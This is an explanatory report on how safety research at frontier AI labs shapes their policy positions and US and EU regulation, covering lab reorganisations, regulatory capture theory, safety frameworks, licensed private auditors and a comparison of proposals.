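# AI safety research in frontier labs' policy work and its influence on regulation

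## What would it mean for safety research to influence regulation?

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, for example from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its operators' control. Much of this research is done at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies also lobby on the laws that would bind them. Since 2023, when governments began in earnest to write rules for general-purpose models, some critics have argued that safety researchers persuaded officials to share their worries, and others that the labs use those worries to get the rules they want. Either could be true, but both claims need more evidence than critics usually give.

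### The actors

A safety researcher is anyone whose research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether or not a lab employs them. Inside a lab, safety researchers test models and look for ways to control them. Their work bears on the company's safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A separate policy team, often called global affairs or public policy, deals with governments and also looks after the company's commercial interests.

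Safety advocates, the organisations and donors that campaign for rules on severe AI risks, are outside the labs. Trade associations are too, but they lobby for many companies at once, including some that only use AI or rent out the computers it runs on. They are influential partly because they seem to speak for everybody. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study based on 17 interviews, one expert said that industry consensus is "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments so often defer to it.

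All of these people are trying to reach legislators and their staff, officials at regulatory agencies, and the governors and presidents who can sign a bill, veto it or act without one.

### Four routes to a rule

The most familiar route is a bill. A legislator introduces it, committees amend it, the chambers vote, and a governor or president signs or vetoes the result. In the United States, this happens in Congress and in all fifty states. Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A federal law or order can also override or block state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. A bipartisan House draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a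 safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Agencies also make rules, under powers that a legislature has given them. A US agency typically publishes a proposed rule and invites anyone to submit written comments. It must consider the important comments before it issues a final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency did not. Agencies also ask for comments on nonbinding guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology did so for its AI Risk Management Framework, and many companies responded.

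A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies without going through the legislature, but the next president can revoke it. The government can also ask companies for a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces. The Trump administration did both on one day in September 2026, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Six companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord containing that deadline is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor.

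The European Union regulates general-purpose AI models through a binding law, the AI Act, and a code of practice. The European Commission proposed the Act, and the Parliament and the member states' governments amended and adopted it. The Act puts duties on companies that provide these models, with heavier duties for the most capable models, but it states them broadly. The code explains in more detail how a company can meet them. Independent experts drafted it with input from labs, researchers and civil society groups. A lab can decline to sign the code but must still obey the Act. People who lose an argument in the Parliament can therefore raise it again a year later, when the code is being drafted.

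### Access and influence

A group has access when decision-makers listen to it, whether or not anything changes afterwards. It has influence when a position, a text or an outcome changes in a way it otherwise would not have. People often confuse the two, I suspect because access is much easier to count. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of high-level European Commission members' registered AI meetings in 2023 were with industry. That figure measures access, but it doesn't show whether the meetings changed European law.

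*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments on lobbying in two US state legislatures, all with null effects. These experiments cannot settle what happens when a large company spends months on the bill it cares about most, but they are a decent reason not to treat frequent meetings with policymakers as evidence of influence.

The opposite mistake is to see no lobbying and conclude that there was no influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, gives the example of farm policy, where the Commission is likely to anticipate the farm lobbies' reaction before it proposes any reform. He also points out that a law may pass easily with hardly any lobbying because interest groups had shaped it before it was officially proposed. An AI bill that copies its main duty from a lab's safety framework could be an example, since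 the lab might have nothing left to ask for by the first hearing.

Four questions keep the different claims apart:

1. Did a lab change its position?
2. Did a legal text change?
3. Did the outcome change?
4. Would it have happened anyway?

Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, warn against equating what a group says it wants with what it wants, since anyone in a negotiation has reason to exaggerate at the start. A lab that appears to soften its opposition may have reached the position it was aiming for. Dated letters to legislators, read alongside what the company's lobbyists asked for in private, are better evidence of what a lab wants than a blog post.

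Changes to a text are the easiest to document because anyone can compare the surviving drafts. It is harder to judge how much a change matters. Dür notes that a group that wins a fifth of its requests may look weak even though that fifth contains everything it really cared about.

An outcome can mean either the official decision or what happens when somebody has to carry it out. A law that orders labs to publish safety frameworks changes official policy on the day it passes, but it changes practice only if some lab then does something it was not already doing.

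The last question determines whether a change counts as influence, and most claims run into trouble on it. In a hypothetical case, a state bill gives labs 30 days to report a serious safety incident, and one lab has written to the legislature supporting that limit. In May the lab's safety researchers circulate a memo showing that the damage from such incidents spreads within a week, and they ask for a 3-day limit. In June the lab sends a new letter backing 3 days, and in July the bill's sponsor amends the text to match. The bill becomes law, and the following year labs that used to take weeks report within 3 days. The lab's position, the bill's text and the labs' reporting times all changed in the direction the researchers wanted, and all after their memo.

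But in April, after a newspaper exposed an incident that a different lab had hidden, the governor had privately told the sponsor that he would veto anything longer than 3 days. The sponsor had already written a redraft but not released it. The lab's lobbyists had heard about it, and the company changed its letter to avoid being on the losing side. All of this would have happened without the memo. The researchers had access and good evidence, and they got everything they asked for, but they had no influence on the law.

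A common way of scoring influence would miss this. Researchers who study *preference attainment* measure how far a decision moved towards what a group wanted. They take the distance from the group's ideal to the starting point and subtract the distance from its ideal to the result. Here that is |3 − 30| − |3 − 3| = 27 days, a perfect score. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't measure what caused the change. If the governor had insisted only on 10 days, the memo might have accounted for the remaining 7.

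Dür compares this method with two others. *Process-tracing* follows the chain of events from a group's request to the decision. It would reveal the governor's threat if anyone left a record of it, but when lobbying is private, researchers may miss a step in the chain and wrongly conclude that the group had no influence. Asking people who was influential is simpler, but it measures only what they believe. In European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power. Dür judges that process-tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, so a finding on which both agree deserves more trust.

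Losing groups, like winning ones, cannot judge their influence from a bill's final text. They may still have had influence if the result would have been worse for them otherwise. This could be true of safety advocates who see a bill weakened, or of a lab that sees one pass over its objections.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is policy that serves the regulated industry against the public interest because of the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues require both an outcome that goes against the public interest and a mechanism by which industry produced it. By this definition, neither a bad law that companies did not influence nor heavy lobbying that ends in a good law is capture.

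Regulatory capture is a reasonable worry for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation tends to drift towards the preferences of concentrated industry groups, which have more resources and more at stake than a scattered public. It argues that rapid innovation and gaps in regulators' knowledge make this drift worse, and both are pronounced in frontier AI. Capture can also produce strict rules. In the classic version, large firms want such rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, though most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were more afraid of rules that are too weak, or of having none.

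How would anyone know it had happened? The economist George Stigler's answer, in the 1970s, was to look at who gains from a regulation and infer its real purpose from that. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has spent a good deal of effort showing why this does not work. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, builds a mathematical model of an agency that approves products, with drug regulation in mind. The agency watches trials in which the harm observed by time *t* is

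X(t) = µt + σz(t)

where µ is the product's true danger, z(t) is random noise and σ is the size of that noise. Approval is hard to undo, so the agency keeps watching until the benefit of approving outweighs both the risk to its reputation and the value of learning more. No firm in the model has more political clout than any other. Even so, firms that submit many products can expect faster and likelier approvals, because the agency knows them better and has less left to find out, and this can hold even for firms whose safety record is below average. Firms that enter a market early also wait less than later ones with better products. An outsider would see a regulator that favours big, established companies, and would be wrong to conclude that they had captured it.

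The same caution applies to AI. A rule's fit with a lab's existing practice doesn't show how the rule came about. The lab's lobbyists might have written it, or a legislator who never met them might have looked for a workable standard and found only the lab's.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require three things before a policy is called captured: an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, a shift in policy from that interest towards the industry's, and intentional action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift. They concede that this standard will miss some real cases, but accept this because they think false diagnoses of capture are far more common. The first requirement is difficult to meet for AI, because the experts in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 goals that regulation ought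 to serve. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the rule were repealed or entirely replaced, from weak capture, where industry has undermined part of a rule that still does some good.

Carpenter and Moss note that activists can also capture regulation if they value something, such as safety, more than the general public does. Anyone who suspects safety advocates of having captured AI policy therefore needs the same three pieces of evidence as someone who suspects industry.

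### Allies and opponents

Labs often side with safety advocates in one policy fight and oppose them in the next, sometimes over the same bill. Hypocrisy is sometimes the reason, but it doesn't have to be. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who gave several reasons why a company might want regulation. Some people at the company may sincerely think that public safety comes first. The company can also gain politically by backing rules when a competitor is behaving badly in public. And a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because that costs it little and forces its rivals to catch up.

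That last motive explains a lot of the back and forth. A lab that already publishes a safety framework can easily support a law that makes everyone publish one. The same lab may fight a clause requiring a third-party audit, a check by an outside body on whether it follows its framework or the law, because the audit would be a new burden. It may also support a federal safety standard on the condition that it preempts state laws, and that condition may lose it the advocates' support.

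According to a congressional staffer in the same study, trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, so a lab can endorse a bill while an association it belongs to tries to defeat it. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. It is therefore better to ask about a particular clause, on a particular date, and who was speaking for the company, than to ask whether a lab supports regulation.

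### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order that requires developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results.
- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen companies promise, at a summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks.
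- **1 August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- **29 September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- **10 July 2025:** The European Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.
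- **December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act.
- **4 June 2026:** Roll Call reports the House draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years.
- **29 September 2026:** The White House announces an executive order and an accord with AI companies.
- **3 December 2026:** Six companies and the White House task force set deadlines under the accord.

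## Who speaks for a frontier lab on policy, and where do safety researchers sit?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the people who lead the drafting and approval of letters to legislators about bills are mostly former officials and lawyers. Safety researchers usually work on other teams, so their findings get into a letter only if the policy team asks for them or the researchers push to include them. All three labs reorganised their researchers and policy staff in 2026, in quite different ways.

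### OpenAI

OpenAI once had a team, AGI Readiness, that did both research and policy. Led by Miles Brundage, it worked on how the company and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person. According to Quartz, it advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for AGI. In October 2024 Brundage announced that he was leaving after more than six years, and OpenAI disbanded the team. A group of economic researchers moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined other teams.

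Brundage wrote in a long post that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). This is one person's account of his own employer, but it bears on influence because researchers who publish can reach officials without going through the policy team, and limits on publication restrict that route. Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, a statement that a lab's policy team seems unlikely to put in a letter to Congress.

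OpenAI had already closed another team, Superalignment, in May 2024. The team researched technical ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its closure was a loss to safety research, but Superalignment was not responsible for turning research into policy advice, so we can infer less from its closure about who shapes the company's positions.

A third team, Mission Alignment, lasted a little longer. Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked the safety researcher Joshua Achiam to set it up in September 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026. *OpenAI权力洗牌*, a Chinese news analysis, reported that Achiam became "chief futurist" and then left in July (徐, 2026). Analysts it cites thought the new title was a promotion in name only.

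The closest thing to a successor to AGI Readiness is Strategic Futures, a small team that Dean Ball joined OpenAI to lead in July 2026. Ball wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the team would report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Its subjects include catastrophic risk, the labour market and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. According to *Dean Ball*, a profile by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, the team handles both legislative proposals and OpenAI's internal governance. Brundage's team had a similar pair of responsibilities.

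The big difference is that it is run by Ball, who came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Next Web (2026) describes him as a policy operator and not a researcher. That may undersell him, since Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government. Still, he is not a safety researcher in the sense used here. He can use safety research, and may use it well, but somebody else has to do it and bring it to him.

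In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The merger may well bring safety researchers closer to the people who train the models, but it does nothing obvious to bring them closer to the people who write policy.

徐 reports a stronger interpretation from industry observers, that OpenAI is sidelining its safety idealists while political operators gain power. The main evidence, that Achiam left and Ball arrived within days of each other, is thin. Achiam had lost his team five months earlier, and OpenAI could have hired Ball, a former White House adviser, without wanting Achiam, a futurist, to leave. The appointments do show that by the summer of 2026 the person with the clearest mandate to shape OpenAI's policy on catastrophic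 risk had built his reputation in government rather than in a laboratory.

### Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic jointly announced two separate units. The Anthropic Institute researches how powerful AI will affect society, and the Public Policy team deals with governments.

Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, leads the Institute as head of public benefit. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, it started with around 30 people, all from three existing research groups. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do, which is clearly safety research. The Societal Impacts group studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research group studies its effects on jobs. The founding hires that Anthropic named leaned towards law and economics. Matt Botvinick came to work on AI and the rule of law,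 and Anton Korinek and Zoë Hitzig on the economy.

Sarah Heck leads Public Policy at Anthropic. She was previously the company's head of external affairs, and before that she worked at the payments company Stripe and on the White House National Security Council. Her team drafts the policy suggestions that Anthropic shares with lawmakers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Its subjects include model safety and transparency, but also export controls, infrastructure spending, "democratic leadership in AI" and protecting households from higher energy bills. A lobbyist covering all of these will sometimes have to choose which to raise in a meeting, and will not always choose safety.

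Separating the red team from the policy team has some advantages. Red team members can publish an alarming result without first working out how it would affect the company's position on a bill, and they don't have to defend that position in public. The drawback is that nothing obliges the policy team to listen to them. Anthropic promised that what the Institute learns will inform how the whole company acts, but that statement of intent doesn't specify who reads what before the company sends a letter.

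Clark is probably the main link between research and policy. He runs a research unit, but he was a technology journalist and then OpenAI's policy director before he co-founded Anthropic, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The ITU lists him as a member of a commission on AI, so he also has access to officials that most people in his unit lack. When he speaks to them, he can draw directly on the red team's findings or on ten years of knowing what policymakers want to hear, and outsiders cannot easily tell which he is relying on.

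### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is part of Google, so both its own policy staff and Google's have a say in its positions. Lawfare's contributor page *Owen Larter* lists Larter as the lab's head of policy and public affairs. Tom Lue, vice-president of frontier AI global affairs, sat above the lab's policy team at least until a reorganisation in September 2026. Stanford University's *Tom Lue* describes a lawyer who had worked at the Justice Department and the White House budget office. He oversaw the lab's legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams at the same time.

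This is close to the opposite of Anthropic's arrangement. Safety specialists and lobbyists had the same boss, who could settle the matter if a specialist thought a proposed rule was too weak and a lobbyist thought it too costly. Safety staff therefore had a short path to the person who decided, but he was responsible for the company's legal exposure and its relations with governments as well as for safety.

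In September Google went further and moved the AI Responsibility team, roughly 90 people, from DeepMind to Global Affairs, which handles government relations, lobbying and public policy for all of Google. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Some members worried about losing their independence and their access to DeepMind's developers, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news item that draws on Quartz. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) also reports concern about whether the team could still spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

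Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, responded to each of these points. She said that the team's work and size would not change, that it would keep its access to DeepMind and computing power, and that Google would continue to support outside publication. Google said it was bringing its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over models and products.

Google had argued differently in 2024, when it moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind so that they would "be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reported. The two moves may not have involved many of the same people. But if closeness to the models was a good reason to move testers into the lab, moving testers out has a drawback that King's promise of access has to make up for.

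This change could make Google's lobbyists better informed, because the people who know whether a model can help make a nerve agent now work in the same department. It could also mean that the testers' findings have to get past managers whose job is to keep governments friendly. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* takes the second view, which is natural for an organisation that defends whistleblowers. Publication is the easiest of King's promises for outsiders to check. If the team keeps publishing results that embarrass Google, the fears were probably overdone. A drop in publications would be harder to interpret, since researchers sometimes have less to report.

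The lab's most famous scientist has spoken on policy directly. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an AI standards body, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. Three weeks later he handed control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) describes the change as part of a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures.

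Hassabis became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) write in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would continue working with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) quotes his duties as model development, research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, which leaves out policy. Because Hassabis speaks about policy but no longer runs the lab, a legislator who hears him propose a standards body may want to ask Google's lobbyists whether they support it.

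### How a researcher's findings can reach a government

A safety researcher who wants to inform a government can publish findings, testify, brief officials, help write a comment to an agency, or review a company position before the company releases it. Outsiders can see much more of some of these routes than others.

Publishing is the most visible way safety researchers take part in policy work. An author's name on a paper is decent evidence that the author did some of the work, but poor evidence of what the company thinks. In November 2026 OpenAI's website carried *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from Ball's Harvard lecture on how people can keep control of their institutions as AI grows more capable. Ball heads the team that shapes OpenAI's frontier policy, yet the essay opens with a disclaimer that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. A junior researcher's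 paper therefore cannot count as the lab's position either.

Testimony is also public, but committees like to hear from the person in charge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He had been a safety researcher at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so he spoke both as a safety researcher and as the head of a company that lawmakers might regulate. Someone reading the transcript cannot separate his knowledge from his interests.

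Labs normally submit public comments under the company's name. In March 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sent the White House comments on what became the AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, signed that company's comments. A signature like his identifies who took responsibility for the text, but not whether safety researchers helped write it or saw it.

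Briefings leave even less of a public record. An official may change a draft because a lab's biosecurity specialist explained a test result over a video call, but often nothing public shows that the call took place. Some of the most effective work by safety researchers could happen this way, as could some of the most effective lobbying, and a researcher who joins a lobbyist's meeting might be doing both.

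Internal review matters most in determining whether safety research shapes a lab's proposals, because it happens before the lab settles its position. The organisation charts suggest that this review could happen with Lue at Google DeepMind, in Ball's team at OpenAI, and somewhere between Clark and Heck at Anthropic, but they don't show that it does.

### Moving between labs and governments

Several of the people who speak for labs used to work for the US government. Ball and Heck worked in White House offices, though Heck spent time at Stripe before joining a lab. Lue held two senior legal posts in government before he joined Alphabet's companies. They know how officials read a proposal and whom to call about it, which is presumably part of why the labs wanted them. The Next Web linked Ball's appointment to OpenAI's preparations for a stock-market debut.

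Safety researchers have tended to move the other way, from labs into government. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's language model alignment team, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. The UK AI Safety Institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. A handful of cases can't establish a pattern, but these moves make sense because each side was short of expertise the other had, whether in how government works or in the models.

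Either kind of move produces access, but it is harder to tell whether it produces influence. Ball, for example, helped write the AI Action Plan and later took a job with a company that the plan affects. A later job offer alone falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, though a critic might suspect that the hope of such a job softened the plan.

People also move between labs. Clark and Hitzig came to Anthropic from OpenAI, and Botvinick had been a research director at Google DeepMind. When two labs propose similar rules, the reason may be that a small circle of people who have worked together carried the same ideas from one employer to the next. Agreement between competitors therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence supports those rules.

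Brundage chose to leave the industry and planned to start or join a nonprofit that studies AI policy. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC, in a statement NBC DFW also carried, that independent research would let him "have an impact on a wider scale". Companies say kind things about people who leave, but this statement is striking because Brundage's job had been to advise OpenAI on policy from the inside.

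### What outsiders cannot see

An organisation chart shows who could have influenced a policy position, but not whether safety researchers did. To find out, an outsider would need to know who saw the draft, what comments they made, and what changed afterwards. It would also help to know who can veto a position. Kwon, Pichai and Amodei are senior enough to stop a letter, but a chief lawyer or a large investor might also be able to, and a safety researcher with a strong objection might or might not get a hearing first.

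Reporting lines can overstate or understate safety researchers' influence on policy. A safety team inside the lobbying department may have no say if its managers never ask for its views, while a researcher outside the department may have a great deal because the chief executive trusts her. Reporting lines also don't show pressure from outside the lab, such as the governor's veto threat in the earlier example of the incident-reporting memo.

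Disputes inside a lab do sometimes become public, usually late and by accident. Achiam testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and 徐 retells the best-known part of the testimony. In 2018, Musk wanted to take control of OpenAI and speed up its work on AGI. When Achiam asked him in a meeting whether building AGI at Tesla would mean sacrificing safety, Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy inscribed with a message never to stop being a jackass for safety.

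## How much of what labs propose comes from safety research?

Labs draft their policy proposals in private, but outsiders can compare the proposals with earlier published research. Two ideas, safety frameworks and private auditing under a government licence, can be traced from publication into American law. Researchers helped invent both, but in each case the law requires less of labs than the researchers proposed.

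Both ideas are designs for who should have to do what once test results are in, not findings like the results themselves. A lab can adopt such a design long before anyone has shown that it works.

### The safety framework

A safety framework is a set of if-then promises. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold set in advance, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the lab must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or trains a stronger one.

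In May 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several outside groups proposed that labs test for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide what to train and release. That September a nonprofit testing team, ARC Evals, published a fuller proposal, under which each lab would state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections and what would make it pause. Beth Barnes led the team, now called METR, which grew out of a research centre that Paul Christiano founded. Both had worked on alignment at OpenAI (Hadfield and Clark, 2023, *Regulatory Markets*), so even the outside proposal came partly from former lab staff.

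Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates its first version to 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its document, so the order of publication is weak evidence of who influenced whom. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals at the time for its help with the policy, which is much better evidence of ARC Evals' influence than similarity between the two documents.

OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Days later, in Seoul, sixteen companies, including some that had never written a framework, promised governments that they would publish one too. The Seoul text kept the most demanding part of the idea, a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But the commitment was voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

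California's SB 53 made the promise a legal duty in 2025. The largest developers must now write a framework, publish it and comply with it. Compliance matters most because a lab that breaks its own framework now breaks the law and risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law left out the pause that was part of the original idea. A lab must describe its thresholds and how it handles the risks, but the law doesn't say where the thresholds should be or require the lab to stop anything when a model crosses one.

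A lab can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, so its legal duty changes whenever it edits the document. Anthropic's framework has been through nine versions, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision isn't bad in itself, since a policy on a fast-moving technology ought to change.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo a third-party audit every year, with the results going to the state's attorney general. That requirement was dropped, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. Illinois's SB 315 largely copies the California law but requires a yearly third-party audit, in which the auditor must report any material deviations and assess the lab's internal controls. By August, ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal AI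 rules, had counted three states with framework laws.

The path from evaluators to statute is therefore well documented, but by the time legislators took up the idea, the labs had spent two years settling what a framework normally contains.

### Licensed private regulators

The second idea, regulatory markets, counts as safety research only in a broad sense. Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) first circulated in December 2019, when Jack Clark, who now leads the Anthropic Institute, was OpenAI's policy director. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor, was working for OpenAI on contract, as she recalled in *Private Governance*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She brought the idea from legal theory and had already set out the basic model in a 2017 book about law in a global economy.

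Ordinary regulation runs directly from a government to a company. Clark and Hadfield put a private regulator in between:

government → licensed private regulator → lab

1. The government sets an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon.
2. It licenses several private regulators whose methods look capable of achieving that outcome.
3. It requires every lab to hire one of them. Labs can choose between regulators, and switch, on cost and efficiency.
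4. It checks the regulators' results and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fail.

Hadfield and Clark work through the weapons example. A government would announce when it will start licensing companies that attack models to find their weaknesses, and the date by which every lab must have a contract with one. An expert group would judge the applicants against a broad principle, such as whether their methods justify "high confidence" that an attacker couldn't get extra help with dangerous toxins. The group would make the principle more specific as it learned. The reason for using a market is that if testing is profitable, private companies will pay to develop better tests, which Hadfield and Clark doubt that government agencies would do.

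A market needs customers, and Hadfield and Clark concede that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a given kind of AI. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent at that scale. The shortage of customers seems a serious problem for regulating frontier models, but much less of one for regulating, for example, the thousands of companies that use AI in hiring.

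The labs would also choose and pay the people who judge them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this rewards leniency. It proposes requiring labs to carry liability insurance instead, so that an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, replies that a lenient regulator loses its whole market if the government takes away its licence. That depends on the government being willing to do so. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite failures to oversee the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

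### From the 2019 paper to SB 813

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of oversight, took the idea to legislatures. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman said on the podcast that "so much of the heart of this idea" came from Hadfield. He also credited Dean Ball, who now runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. According to LawAI, Fathom turned Ball's version of the idea into model legislation.

SB 813, a 2025 California bill backed by Fathom, would have let private bodies certify companies that chose to take part and given those certified some protection from lawsuits. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories of a supporting letter. But the bill stalled that year, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported.

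By June 2026 the bill proposed a state commission that would write two tiers of safety standards, but the law Newsom signed on 9 September has neither the commission nor the tiers. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. Applicants propose their own tests and metrics. Labs may pay them, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending IVOs that mislead it or have conflicts of interest.

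However, the signed law doesn't require labs to hire an auditor, and a lab that hires one gets no immunity, because a court may treat the audit as relevant but not as conclusive. Clark and Hadfield would have required labs to take part, and the 2025 bill would have given participating labs legal protection. Without either, a lab's main reasons to take part are its reputation and whatever weight a court gives the audit. The law also leaves out the outcomes that government was supposed to set.

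The bill's link to Hadfield's 2019 paper with Clark is documented. Fathom sponsored the bill, Fathom's co-founder credits Hadfield, and Hadfield traces the AI version of the idea to that paper. The evidence is weaker for the parts that survived into law, because other people were asking for something similar. In its press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, credits the governor's expert panel with recommending third-party evaluation. Business groups fighting a separate bill on AI auditors had also complained that such auditors had no agreed standards or credentials, a concern that a state scheme for approving auditors partly addresses. California might well have passed a similar law without the 2019 paper.

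Legislation outside California keeps more of the original proposal. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, restoring the compulsion that California left out. Connecticut has created an opt-in pilot scheme with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it. Hadfield praised the Connecticut scheme in Fathom's announcement, perhaps because she prefers a weak version to none, but she still calls in her 2026 article for penalties on companies that don't engage a licensed regulator.

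Anthropic, where Clark now works, has not taken up his model. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) asks governments to explore licensing for outside evaluators, but says that ideally a government agency could do the evaluating itself. Hadfield and Clark chose private regulators largely because they doubted that governments could do this well.

### What the labs propose now

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a full set of federal proposals in June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* first and Anthropic's framework about a week later. A 2024 *Science* article by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues is a useful benchmark for both, and it recommends some form of every measure below. However, Hadfield notes that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, considers their fears ridiculous.

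| Measure | Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 | Law, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | If-then promises until regulation is ready | Required | Required, with yearly certification of compliance | Required by laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| Incident reports | Required | Required | Required within 15 days | California allows 15 days, New York 72 hours |
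| Whistleblower protection | Required | Required | Required, with anonymous internal channels | California protects staff who report serious risks |
| Outside audits | Deep access for auditors from the start of development | Yearly audit of compliance | Regular outside reviews of the lab's risk reports | Yearly in Illinois, voluntary in California |
| Capability testing before release | Required, and the lab must show that its model is safe | Required, by a federal body | Required, by the lab, with regular outside evaluation | The EU requires testing; no US law requires a model to pass |
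| Liability | For harm that a lab could foresee and prevent | For severe harm, with no blanket exemption | No immunity for labs that comply | Mostly ordinary injury law |
| Licensing | Governments should be ready to license development | For assessors at most, not labs | Perhaps for evaluators, not labs | No US licence for labs |
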